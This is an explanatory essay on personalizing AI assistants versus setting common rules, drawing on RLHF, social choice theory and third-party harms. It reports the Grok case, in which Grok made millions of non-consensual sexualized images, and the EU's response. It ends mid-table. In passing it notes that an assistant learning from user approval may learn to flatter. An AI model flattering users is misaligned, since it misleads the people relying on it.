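# When AI behaviour can be left to each user and when it needs a collective decision

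## Users, other people and the two ways to align an assistant

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, that answers questions and carries out tasks at a person's request. Its developer decides how it behaves, including how long its answers are, what tone they take and which requests it declines. Many people use the same assistant and want different things from it. The developer can make it behave differently for each user according to that user's preferences, which is called personalization, or make it follow a common rule, which is one standard of behaviour for every user. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that works on making AI systems pursue the goals people want them to, have argued for both. Much of their dispute is about who bears the consequences of what the assistant does.

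Take two requests to one assistant. One user writes "answer me more briefly". Another writes "make a picture of my neighbour undressed".

Users often disagree about how long an answer should be. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two collections of human judgements on assistants' answers. In the first, four people compared each pair of answers, and their preferences diverged on about 39% of the pairs. In the second, with three to five people per pair, the figure was 24%. The researchers sorted samples of these disagreements by cause and found that length was the most frequent, playing a part in 38% of the sampled disagreements in the first collection and 44% in the second. For example, the judges split over a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer to a prompt asking whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. An assistant can satisfy both preferences,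 because giving one user a short answer doesn't prevent another from getting a long one.

Even if every user wanted to be able to request pictures like the one of the neighbour, she would still have a complaint, whether or not she had ever used the assistant. The amount of disagreement among users is therefore a poor guide to whether each can be left to choose. Choices are independent when each person's welfare depends only on their own assistant and one person's setting does not restrict another's. The choice of answer length looks independent, but the request for the picture plainly is not.

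### How an assistant learns from comparisons

Assistants get much of their manner from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains them using people's comparisons between answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method in three steps.

First, developers need a language model that can reliably follow a question, which a model trained only to predict internet text cannot do. When Lambert gave one such model the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida and scraps of web text. A model with further training named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. Second, people compare answers to the same prompt, and developers use the comparisons to fit a separate reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Third, the assistant produces answers,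 the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers now combine RLHF with other training, including reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. According to Lambert, RLHF mostly shapes style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

The usual way to fit a reward model is the Bradley-Terry formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to one prompt, the probability that a person prefers A is

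P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises that chance to about 73%. The formula doesn't take into account who is comparing the answers. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that the method assumes everybody's judgements reflect one true reward function, plus noise.

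*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives an example in which 60% of judges prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with careful caveats. The score gap that best fits these figures is about 0.4 in favour of directness. The gap would be the same if all the judges had the same preference but wavered, each choosing the direct answer six times in ten. The scores therefore don't show whether the judges disagree with each other or are each unsure, and the third step then pushes the assistant towards directness for everybody.

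Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on each of their two collections and tested them on 500 held-out examples from each. The models scored one answer above the other by about as much when people disagreed as when they agreed, although the arithmetic above implies that disagreement should at least narrow the gap. Training on the majority's choice alone, as developers commonly do, would explain some of this, but the result also held when the researchers trained on every individual judgement.

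*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers first designed RLHF around a single person's feedback. Developers now almost always apply it to comparisons from many people, so using one reward model for everybody is more a by-product of pooling the data than a considered decision.

Personalization makes the score depend on the user as well as the answer, written r(answer, user), so the same answer can rate highly for one user and poorly for another. An easier method leaves the reward model unchanged and puts the user's wishes in the text the assistant processes before it answers, which is roughly what happens when somebody types "answer me more briefly". With either method, the forty people who like caveats can get them without making the answers worse for the other sixty.

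Neither version includes the neighbour, who is not the user and is probably not one of the judges. A score based only on the requesting user's satisfaction would rate the picture highly. Her interests count indirectly when developers ask the judges to rate answers for harmlessness as well as helpfulness, but then they depend on how well strangers imagine her position. The data also have no label for such cases. Zhang and colleagues collected one disagreement over a prompt about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. It is recorded in the same format as the disagreement over the necklace, as a preference for one answer over another, although the answer may affect an animal that took no part in the exchange.

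### Third parties, external effects and aggregation rules

A third party is anyone, apart from the user, whom the assistant's words or actions affect. This includes other users, so the neighbour is a third party whether or not she has an account with the same assistant.

An external effect, which economists call an externality, is a cost or benefit that one user's choice places on third parties. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) adds that the AI system must affect these people without their agreement and without compensation from whoever benefits. The case would be different if the neighbour had commissioned the picture herself. The paper's examples include harms such as intrusive surveillance, manipulation of consumers and unfair discrimination between job applicants, and benefits such as a research tool whose discoveries are worth far more to society than to its developer.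 External effects can also work through prices, as when automation lowers the wages of people who never used the system.

An aggregation rule is a procedure, such as majority voting, that turns many people's preferences into one decision. List's *Social Choice Theory* describes its field as the study of collective decision procedures, whose inputs may be votes, preferences, judgements or levels of welfare. Settling how long one user's answers should be does not require an aggregation rule, but settling whether the assistant makes nude images of real people for anyone requires one, or some other source of authority.

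The choice of voting rule can decide the outcome even when the voters and their rankings stay the same. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters who each rank three options, A, B and C. C wins if every option earns two points for a first place and one for a second. A wins if the option with the fewest first places drops out and its votes pass to those voters' next choice. B wins under a method that compares the options two at a time and, if each option loses to another, discards the narrowest majority.

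### Direct and social alignment

Calling an AI system "aligned" doesn't specify whose goals it serves. Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment, where the system pursues its operator's goals whatever the effect on others, from social alignment, where the system's goals take account of everyone it affects. They define the operator as whoever creates, runs and controls the system, but acknowledge that in practice several parties may share these jobs. This is normal with a chat assistant, which a company builds and a user instructs. For the two requests above, the relevant operator is the user.

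Korinek and Balwit's examples show how direct and social alignment can differ. Ted builds a program to screen job applications and removes race from the training data to avoid racial bias. The program still infers race from names, addresses and schools, and its decisions are biased. This is a failure of direct alignment because the program doesn't do what Ted wanted. Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network, learns that it is increasing political polarization, and carries on. The system does what he wanted but harms society, so the failure is one of social alignment. In a second version of the story, the same system has the same effect, but Mark is dismayed by it. This is a failure of direct alignment as well, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. Whether direct alignment failed therefore depends on what Mark wanted, even though the software is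 the same.

Direct and social alignment need different solutions. Direct alignment means working out what the operator wants, conveying it to the system, and getting the system to act on it. All three tasks are hard, but the operator has every reason to want them done, and better engineering helps with each. Social alignment changes the first task, because the goals have to reflect many people who want incompatible things. An operator who gains from a system and suffers none of its harm may also see no reason to change it, so somebody else has to set terms. Better engineering on the operator's behalf can then make matters worse. For example, an image generator used to harm a neighbour does so more reliably if it follows instructions more faithfully.

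Aligning an AI system with society requires a view of what society prefers, and Korinek and Balwit concede that a complete one is out of reach. People may agree that A is better than both B and C but disagree about whether B is better than C. Korinek and Balwit therefore define a system as socially aligned if its choices respect the rankings on which society generally agrees. Where there is no agreed ranking, people sometimes still agree to leave each other free, but sometimes they disagree about that too.

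LaCroix (2026) makes a similar point in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, also starting from the economics of delegation. LaCroix treats alignment as a matter of governance, which means asking whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs.

### Four positions

Gârbacea argues that developers should learn individual preferences and stop training for an "average user" who matches no real person. Someone whose preferences on formality, detail and style are all in the minority gets an assistant that is wrong on all three, and could get a better one without making it worse for the majority. As evidence, Gârbacea cites improvements of 15–30% over non-personalized models on LaMP, a benchmark for personalized text. Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization", in which users choose their own settings within limits fixed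 for everyone. Tone, length and format may vary freely, while value-laden and sensitive topics call for safeguards. The standards for factual accuracy and for content that harms third parties stay the same for all users, whatever they say they prefer.

Conitzer and colleagues argue that current practice already aggregates preferences, but opaquely. They want developers to use social choice theory to decide who gives feedback, in what form, and how to combine it. Ideally, they would count the preferences of everyone the system will affect, including the neighbour's. In one of their proposals, a jury ranks the possible answers to a prompt, and developers merge the rankings by an explicit rule before training a reward model on them. They also consider separate systems for separate groups, much as a group that cannot agree on a restaurant might split up for dinner. But a national government may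 need one system for all its citizens, and several systems with competing goals may conflict.

Korinek and Balwit assign external effects to governance. Existing norms and laws bind the people who operate AI systems, and so indirectly bind the systems. New capabilities open gaps in these rules. Mass surveillance, for example, needed little regulation while it was too expensive to carry out. To fill such gaps, they suggest impact assessments, informal norms among developers, bans, taxes, and rules that apply to the AI system itself as well as to its operator. The aim is a balance that society would choose, which would still leave some external effects. For example, a system that displaces some jobs may be worth having if it creates a great deal of value.

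Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that preferences, whether one user's or everybody's combined, are the right target for alignment. They would align each system with standards suited to its social role, negotiated by the people with a stake in it. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant, which serves its user and respects that user's autonomy but might talk an angry user out of doing harm, and might refuse a request to harm someone directly. This role leaves room for personalization. The negotiators may never agree, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that disagreement is dangerous only when a system has large effects on others, and that little is lost if each party runs its own system where those effects are minimal.

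## Testing whether each user's choice can stand alone

If users' choices are independent, a developer can give each user the setting that suits them best, and no other arrangement would be better for anyone. The proof is short, but it depends on conditions that fail easily, so testing whether a behaviour can be left to each user mostly means checking those conditions.

### The result and its proof

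Suppose there are n users. Let x_i be the setting of user i's assistant, such as the length of its answers, and let u_i(x_i) be user i's welfare at that setting. This assumes that each user's welfare depends only on their own setting. Assume also that any combination of settings is possible, and that each user has a favourite setting, x_i*, at which their welfare is highest.

If a measure of social welfare, W(u_1, …, u_n), rises whenever one person's welfare rises and everyone else's stays the same, then W is highest when every user has their favourite setting.

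To prove it, start from any other combination. Move user 1 to x_1*. User 1's welfare rises or stays the same and nobody else's changes, so W doesn't fall. Do the same for user 2, and so on up to user n. Everybody now has their favourite and W has not fallen at any step, so the starting combination was no better. In symbols, u_i(x_i*) ≥ u_i(x_i) for every i, and therefore

W(u_1(x_1*), …, u_n(x_n*)) ≥ W(u_1(x_1), …, u_n(x_n))

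The developer doesn't have to choose between total welfare, totals that give some people extra weight, and measures that favour the worse off, because the same settings come out best on all of them. This may not hold for measures that treat inequality as bad in itself. For example, suppose a measure takes two users' total welfare and subtracts twice the gap between them. If one user goes from 5 to 9 and the other from 5 to 6, the measure falls from 10 to 9, although both are better off.

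The proof supports Gârbacea's claim that personalization helps some users at nobody else's expense, but only where choices are independent.

### Three users and one answer length

Suppose Ana wants answers of 50 words, Ben wants 200 and Chloe wants 800. Each loses one point of welfare for every word an answer is over or under their preferred length.

| Setting | Ana's miss | Ben's miss | Chloe's miss | Total | Largest |
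|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 words for all (the mean) | 300 | 150 | 450 | 900 | 450 |
| 200 words for all (the median) | 150 | 0 | 600 | 750 | 600 |
| 425 words for all (the midpoint) | 375 | 225 | 375 | 975 | 375 |
| Personal lengths | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best shared length depends on what the developer wants to minimize. A length of 200 words minimizes the total miss, and 425 minimizes the largest miss for any user. The mean, 350, minimizes the sum of the squared misses, which gives large misses more weight. If Chloe's misses counted three times, 800 would minimize the total miss. If each user has a personal length, none of these choices makes a difference.

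A shared length can also give users a reason to lie. If the developer takes the mean, Chloe can claim to want 2,150 words and bring the mean up to 800. If the developer takes the median, lying doesn't help her, because any claim above 200 leaves the median where it was and a lower claim can only move it further from 800. If each user sets their own length, she can get 800 words by asking for them.

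### Why Arrow's theorem doesn't stand in the way

Arguments about combining preferences often appeal to a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets it out. Suppose there are at least three options, and somebody wants a procedure that turns people's rankings of them into one social ranking. Arrow proved that no procedure meets all of these requirements:

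- It works whatever rankings people happen to have, and always produces a consistent ranking.
- If everybody prefers A to B, the social ranking puts A above B.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences always prevail.
- The social ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank those two options.

Majority voting can fail to produce a consistent ranking. If three people rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

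Gârbacea cites the theorem as a reason to doubt that one reward signal can represent everybody, while conceding that its formal conditions don't carry over directly to RLHF. The length example suggests that the theorem doesn't explain why a shared answer leaves some users dissatisfied. Ana, Ben and Chloe each like an answer less the further it is from their preferred length, in either direction, which economists call single-peaked preferences. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that an odd number of voters with such preferences never produce a cycle, and that the median voter's favourite wins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with three bears voting on the temperature of a common pot of porridge. In the length example, 200 words is the median preference, so it beats any other length in a majority vote. Ana's and Chloe's preferred lengths still differ from it by a combined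 750 words, and no voting rule could give both what they want, because everyone has to share one length.

With personal settings, each option is a list containing one length for each user. Arrow noted that if people judge social outcomes only by their own consumption, a procedure needs to handle only rankings of that kind. *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains* (Le Breton and Weymark, 2002) surveys cases where people care only about their own part of the outcome. In these cases, a procedure that ranks every list and meets Arrow's other requirements still has a dictator if people's possible preferences are varied enough.

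The developer avoids this difficulty by not ranking every list. One list might give Ana 50 words, Ben 200 and Chloe 300, while another gives them 500, 200 and 750. Chloe loses 500 points under the first list, while Ana loses 450 and Chloe 50 under the second. Deciding which list is better means weighing Chloe's loss against Ana's, and Arrow doubted that adding up different people's welfare made sense. But the list 50, 200, 800 is available and nobody prefers any other, so the developer can pick it without ranking the others.

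### Four ways the result can fail

**Effects on others.** Suppose Chloe's length setting also governs the emails her assistant writes to Ana, and Ana loses two points for every word beyond 50 she has to read. At Chloe's favourite setting of 800 words, the only loss is Ana's 1,500 points. At 50 words, the only loss is Chloe's 750 points, so her favourite no longer gives the highest total. The proof fails because moving Chloe to her favourite changes somebody else's welfare. If Ana lost only half a point per word, 800 would still give the better total, but showing this requires comparing the two women's losses.

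**Nosy preferences.** Suppose instead Chloe never emails anybody, but Ben dislikes the thought of other people reading 800-word answers. His welfare then depends on her setting, just as Ana's did. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, defines a nosy preference as one about outcomes for other people. Its examples include not wanting others to see bomb-building instructions and wanting to protect people from their own choices. The proof fails if the measure of welfare includes any such preference. Whether to include them is a moral question, which the algebra does not settle.

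**Shared constraints.** Users who care only about their own assistant may still be unable to have the behaviour they prefer, for example because they all use the same model. If the developer trains one set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and offers no way to vary the behaviour, Ana, Ben and Chloe must all get replies of the same length. This is the situation in the first three rows of the table. Training on conflicting judgements then amounts to a collective decision, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out.

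Some behaviours are easier than others to vary between users who share the same model weights. An instruction in the prompt is enough to change answer length, but according to Gârbacea, prompts can steer surface behaviour and struggle to reshape the reasoning underneath. For deeper changes, developers can train an adapter, a small set of extra weights for a particular user. Gârbacea cites S-LoRA, a system that serves thousands of adapters at once on a single graphics processor, though memory limits and the lack of data on new users remain problems. As the engineering improves, a behaviour that now needs a common setting may no longer need one.

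Users may also be able to choose another company's model. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) examines when a market of AI providers would serve users who want different things. In its market model, providers who can commit to different conversation rules for different users may help even if no provider shares any user's goals. Providers that must offer everybody the same model can also serve all users, but guaranteeing this requires stronger assumptions. One set of weights per company is therefore less restrictive than one set for everybody, provided users have suitable alternatives.

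A fixed computing budget causes a different problem. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe want 1,050 words in total, but the system can produce only 600. As long as nobody gets more than they want, the total shortfall is 450 words however the developer divides the 600, so total welfare can't settle the division. Giving Ana and Ben everything they asked for leaves Chloe with 350 words. Cutting every request by the same proportion gives Ana, Ben and Chloe about 29, 114 and 457 words. Making the largest shortfall as small as possible gives Chloe all 600 words and the other two none, which few people would call fair. The developer needs a rule for sharing, even though no user cares what the others receive.

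Le Breton and Weymark describe a similar case in which a group must divide up different objects, such as rooms in a college, so that each person gets one and none are left over. Everybody cares only about their own room. With four or more people, no procedure for ranking the possible allocations meets Arrow's requirements. With three people, there is a procedure that does, but it lets one person rank half the allocations and a second person rank the other half. Even when people care only about their own share, their choices aren't independent if two people can want the same room.

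**Users may misjudge what serves them.** In the proof, each user gets the setting that is best for their welfare. Letting users choose has the same result only if they pick that setting. Suppose Ana asks for 50 words out of habit but needs 200 to follow an explanation of her new medicine. She loses 150 points of welfare by choosing 50.

The Stanford chapter uses the term "inversion problem" for the gap between what people do and what they want. In its example, a smart pantry offers a user Doritos and infers that he prefers them because he always takes them. He may want healthier food but give in whenever the crisps are there. Fatigue can also make choices a poor guide to preferences, as doctors' prescribing patterns change over the course of a day. An assistant that learns from its user's choices may learn the effects of habit or tiredness instead of the user's preferences, and one that learns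 from a user's approval may learn to flatter.

This can justify protecting the user. The assistant might suggest a longer answer, ask whether the short one was clear, or refuse to leave out a warning about the medicine. People can disagree about how far a developer may overrule an adult, but they don't have to weigh Ana's welfare against Ben's or Chloe's, since the setting that serves her best still doesn't harm them. The developer needs better information about Ana, which a poll of other users' preferred lengths wouldn't provide.

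Users' interests conflict if the developer can't tell who needs protecting. A compulsory warning in every answer about medicine may help Ana but irritate a pharmacist who asks fifty such questions a day. If both must have the same setting, the developer has to weigh one user's interests against the other's. This shared constraint disappears if the pharmacist can turn the warning off without changing Ana's setting.

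### Sorting one behaviour apart from another

Some of an assistant's behaviours may pass the test while others fail. An assistant could let each user choose the length of its answers but follow one rule for everyone on nude images of real people. This split makes sense only if people can judge the two behaviours separately.

The Stanford chapter gives a formal condition. Let A be any package of features that doesn't include feature f. A person's preferences are separable if

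A with f is better than A alone ⇔ f is better than nothing

Preferences are separable when whether somebody wants an extra feature doesn't depend on which features they already have. A group with separable preferences can vote on each feature separately, using a majority for one and perhaps unanimity for another. The chapter calls this voting by committees. In this setting, these are the only voting schemes that allow any combination of features to be chosen and give nobody a reason to lie.

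Voting on each feature separately can leave everyone worse off than adopting them all. Suppose three colleagues share one assistant and are deciding whether it should ask clarifying questions, link to sources and add closing summaries. Each colleague gains three points from a different feature and loses one point from each of the other two. Every feature is rejected by two votes to one, so everyone scores zero. If they had adopted all three, each would have gained one point overall. With personal settings, each could turn on only the feature they like and gain three points.

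Separability fails when two features are harmless alone but harmful together. For example, a member of the public might want an assistant to discuss explosives, so that people can learn how mining or demolition works, and might also want it to give full technical detail, which improves answers about cooking, car repair and tax. Together, these features produce instructions for a bomb. Someone who approves each feature separately ends up with a combination they would reject. The Stanford chapter makes the same point about training assistants to be both helpful and harmless, since a very helpful answer may unavoidably carry some risk of harm.

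The developer can often fix this by dividing the features differently. If "detail about explosives" is a separate feature, it can have a common rule while users still control the detail on everything else. Features like length are harder to separate. A 50-word answer about a medicine may have no room for a safety warning, so a user who sets the length also partly decides what safety information appears. The developer could exempt such warnings from the word limit, but would first have to notice that the limit affects them.

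### Gârbacea's three categories

Gârbacea's proposal for bounded personalization rests on sorting behaviours into three groups.

| Treatment | Behaviours | Reason given by Gârbacea |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to personalize | Style, tone, length, format, level of expertise, language register | The effects fall mainly on the user |
| Needs safeguards | Value-laden topics, sensitive content, vulnerable people, emotionally charged situations | Personalization could reinforce harmful patterns |
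| Must stay universal | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, content that harms third parties, misinformation | The effects fall on others |

The first group mostly passes the test above, as long as only the user reads the answer. Tone is the user's own business in a conversation about gardening, but if the assistant drafts a letter to the user's tenant, the tone affects the tenant too.

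The middle group mixes failures that affect the user with failures that affect other people. An assistant that feeds a lonely user's low opinion of himself fails to serve that user. Gârbacea's safeguards suit this problem because they mostly let users see, correct and override what the system has learned about them. They do less to protect other people, because a user who has full control over an assistant that encourages his hostility towards his neighbours may be content with it.

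Factual accuracy fits awkwardly in the last group. Some falsehoods harm other people. If Ben's assistant confirms his mistaken belief that measles vaccines don't work, he may skip the vaccine and infect somebody. But if he wants it to agree that a 1995 film came out in 1994, and he never mentions the film to anyone, it is hard to see how anyone else is harmed. If effects on other people were the only reason for a universal standard, Ben should be free to have the assistant agree with him about the film's date.

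Gârbacea could reply that people pass answers on. If users can adjust accuracy, Ana can't rely on anything Ben shows her from his assistant unless she knows his settings. This external effect is real, even for trivial facts. But in the case of the film it is too small to support the whole argument, and there is no such effect if Ben keeps the answer to himself.

A better reason to protect accuracy is that it serves the user. Somebody who asks when a film came out normally wants to know. If Ben switches on a setting that makes the AI tell him what he would like to hear, he can't see which later answers it has changed, and one of them may be the dose of a medicine. He can't easily judge the setting because he would already need to know the truth. This is the same failure as Ana's 50-word habit, and it justifies protection even if nobody else is affected. Gârbacea's explanation of the universal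 group also includes content that could harm users themselves, which effects on other people can't explain.

A common standard of accuracy also disappoints fewer users than a common answer length. Setting one length for everyone disappoints Ana and Chloe, whereas all users who want to know the film's release date want the same answer. Finding that answer takes evidence, and a majority vote for 1994 wouldn't change it.

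The reason chosen for restricting false statements matters when a user knowingly asks for one. If Ben wants an alternative history in which the film came out in 1994, he isn't misled, and the assistant can write it for him. A ban on all false statements would be too broad because it would prevent this. The fixed rule should be that the assistant doesn't present a falsehood as true to somebody relying on it.

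Gârbacea also counts emphasis among the things that developers may personalize, because its effects are mainly internal. But an answer about a vaccine could list every known side effect without saying how rare they are or what the vaccine prevents, and still contain only true statements. A user who had chosen that emphasis could end up with a belief as wrong as if the assistant had lied. For questions like this one, emphasis cannot be separated from accuracy, so a developer who lets the user set the emphasis also gives up some control over accuracy.

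## Finding harm to particular people outside the conversation

A developer who wants to know whether a behaviour affects third parties has to go looking for them, because they take no part in the conversation and give no feedback on it. The developer can do this for one behaviour at a time by asking:

- Who appears in what the assistant produces?
- Who receives it?
- Whose information does it use?
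- Who bears the act it makes possible?

Suppose a landlord asks an assistant for a letter ending a lease because of noise, pastes in the caretaker's notes, and mentions that the woman downstairs complained. The letter refers to her, goes to the tenant, and uses dates from the caretaker's notes. The tenant's children, whom nobody has mentioned, lose their home. The same person can also be the answer to several of the questions, as a neighbour is when a user asks for a picture of her undressed.

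For each person on the list, the developer then asks whether that person agreed and can undo the effect. Agreement has to cover the particular use. Somebody who posts a holiday photo agrees to people looking at it, but not to everything that software can do with it. To undo an effect, a person has to know about it and have an affordable way to reverse it.

If everyone on the list agreed to the effect or can easily undo it, the user can usually decide alone. If someone did not agree and cannot undo it, the developer has a reason to consider a limit, but that doesn't settle the matter, because some things may be done to people without their consent. A landlord may sometimes make the tenant leave the flat, and a journalist may sometimes publish a hostile article about a politician. The list leaves out harms that appear only when many users make the same choice, and people whose only complaint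 is that they find the output offensive.

### Grok and the photographs on X

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is available on his social network, X. It gained an "edit image" feature in the second half of December 2025. According to NDTV Profit's *'No Place In Europe'*, users then tagged Grok in posts and asked it for sexually explicit images of other users. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* dates the surge in requests to 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

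Users could make a request to Grok with a photo and a few words. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* lists women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors among the people pictured, and adds that ordinary photos posted online were enough. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes how users had Grok undress children in images, put them in sexualized positions and sometimes show them suffering physical harm.

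The developer's questions have these answers for a typical request:

| Question | Who | Did they agree? | Can they undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appears? | The person in the photo | No | No: X can delete the post, but not the copies people have saved |
| Who receives it? | Whoever reads the thread on X | Only the person who asked | They can scroll on, but they have seen it |
| Whose information? | The person in the photo | To people seeing the photo, not to the edit | Only by removing their photos beforehand |
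| Who bears the act? | The person in the photo, if somebody uses the picture to humiliate or blackmail them | No | No |

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, also said that taking such pictures down afterwards is far from enough, in a statement that the Romanian site Ziare.com carried in *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală*.

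Published counts run into the millions, but they measure different things. The Decoder, citing the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit, reports at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days. Eunews (2026) attributes a count of 3 million images to CCDH, and El Español's *Bruselas lanza otro expediente sancionador contra X por las imágenes sexualizadas* (2026) gives the same total, with 23,000 images of minors. CCDH also estimated that about 65% of images contained sexualized depictions of men, women or children. If the 3 million images are that 65%, the full set contained about 4.6 million.

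These figures depend on what counts as sexualized. Eunews calls the 3 million images "sexually explicit", but a picture of a woman in a bikini can be sexualized without being explicit. The figure for minors is even less certain, because it is under 1% of the total and nobody can reliably tell a person's age from a picture. If one adult in 200 was miscounted as a child, that error alone would account for about 15,000 of the 23,000. The overall scale is much less doubtful, since even 1.8 million images in nine days is 200,000 a day.

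### What X and the regulators did

In early January, xAI said it was working on a fix. X restricted the feature on 8 January, according to The Decoder, and took further measures later that month. The European Commission considered them inadequate. El Español quotes a spokesman as saying that limiting the images was not enough and that X had to eliminate them completely.

On 26 January the Commission opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. According to the statement in Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026), it is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's functions, and whether X sent the Commission a risk report before releasing them. X could be fined up to 6% of its turnover. In December 2025 the Commission had fined X €120 million for other breaches, including misleading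 verification badges. Paris prosecutors widened an existing inquiry into X to cover the images, and Nairametrics also mentions investigations and regulatory action in the UK, Malaysia and Indonesia. The Commission had not announced the outcome of its investigation when Vergnolle wrote in December 2026.

Vergnolle, who has studied X's risk assessments, found that none of X's three annual reports under the DSA had mentioned Grok as a risk. The reports treated protecting minors mainly as a matter of age checks and minors' access to the platform, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". This approach focuses on children who use the platform, but a child in someone else's photo may have no account, so age checks do nothing for them.

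### Why better service would have made things worse

Suppose 100 people each ask for a picture of a different woman undressed, and the system produces a convincing one for 60 of them. An engineer aiming for user satisfaction would count the other 40 requests as failures. Fixing those failures would satisfy 40 more users by creating pictures of 40 more women without their consent. Personalization would add to the harm if the system learned which users like such pictures and began to suggest them.

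The proof that personal settings are best fails here because each picture lowers somebody else's welfare. Nobody has measured whether the woman pictured loses more than the user gains, but on any ordinary view of welfare she does. The user gains some amusement, while the EU's lawmakers describe such pictures as sexual violence that can do lasting psychological harm.

Many of the people in the pictures were users of X, but personal settings would not have protected them. A woman could have told Grok never to make nude pictures for her, but that instruction would not have applied to requests from someone else who had her photo.

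### The European Union's ban

The European Parliament announced in mid-January that it would seek a ban on "nudifier" apps, as Eunews reported. Until then EU law had dealt with deepfakes indirectly, through rules on privacy and transparency. Michael McNamara, one of the members steering the new law through the Parliament, said people saw a gap in EU law, according to Euronews (2026).

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. It prohibits placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that generates or manipulates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". A separate clause bans systems that generate child sexual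 abuse material, regardless of consent, though the law allows for criminal investigations and safety testing.

The ban's conditions differ for the company that provides a system and the "deployer" that uses it:

| Who | When they break the ban |
|---|---|
| Provider | Making such material is the system's intended purpose |
| Provider | People can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from the system without significant technical changes, and it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards |
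| Deployer | They use a system for the purpose of making such material |

For a general-purpose chatbot such as Grok, the condition about safeguards matters most. Under the amended act, the ban applies to any provider that puts systems on the EU market, wherever the provider is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. A man who uses AI to make a nude image from a photo of his neighbour for his own amusement will therefore generally be subject to national criminal law, or to a claim she brings herself, rather than to this ban. The regulation leaves both routes open.

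The ban also excludes cartoons, images of unidentifiable people, and partly nude images in which the intimate parts are covered. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* reports that Grok's output included fake pictures of Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, in a bikini. Such pictures may well fall outside the ban, although she didn't agree to them. So the count of 3 million sexualized images doesn't show how many the ban would have covered.

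The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce it, and the maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide turnover. People can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. On the first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The Commission also published draft guidelines on the ban, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

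Enforcement started unevenly. UA.News, citing Politico, says people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular undressing sites that day. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had yet to appoint their regulators, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments.

Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new prohibition or only the will to enforce the DSA. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped to design the ban, argues in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) that banning the technology was better than continuing to reprimand platforms. The ban does cover more sites, since the DSA duties at issue in X's case apply to very large platforms and not to small undressing sites. But a ban that leaves nine of the ten leading sites online needs enforcing as much as the DSA does. Philipp Hacker, a law professor whom Entrevue also quotes, expects only that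 the pictures will be harder to make and that large companies will have to think more about safeguards.

### What an assistant remembers about a friend

Other third parties have claims that are easier to dispute. Suppose Marta tells her assistant that her friend Leo has started drinking again, and asks how she can support him. The assistant stores what she said for later conversations.

The answer includes information about Leo. He didn't agree to this, and he can't delete the record because he doesn't know it exists. In both respects, his position is much like that of the woman in the photograph. Yet people often confide in a sister or a doctor about their friends, and few would expect Marta to get Leo's permission first.

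Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity helps explain why. It treats privacy as information flowing according to the norms of its setting. For example, a doctor may pass a patient's test results to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. The results are equally sensitive in both cases, but patients expect only the specialist to see them.

Stanford's textbook chapter lists five parameters that determine whether a flow of information is appropriate: the sender, the subject, the recipient, the type of data and the transmission principle, or the rules for what may happen to the information next. Suppose Marta later uses the same assistant to compare candidates, including Leo, for a job at her company. The assistant mentions Leo's drinking in a summary for the hiring panel.

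| Parameter | Marta asks for advice | The assistant writes the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Marta | The assistant |
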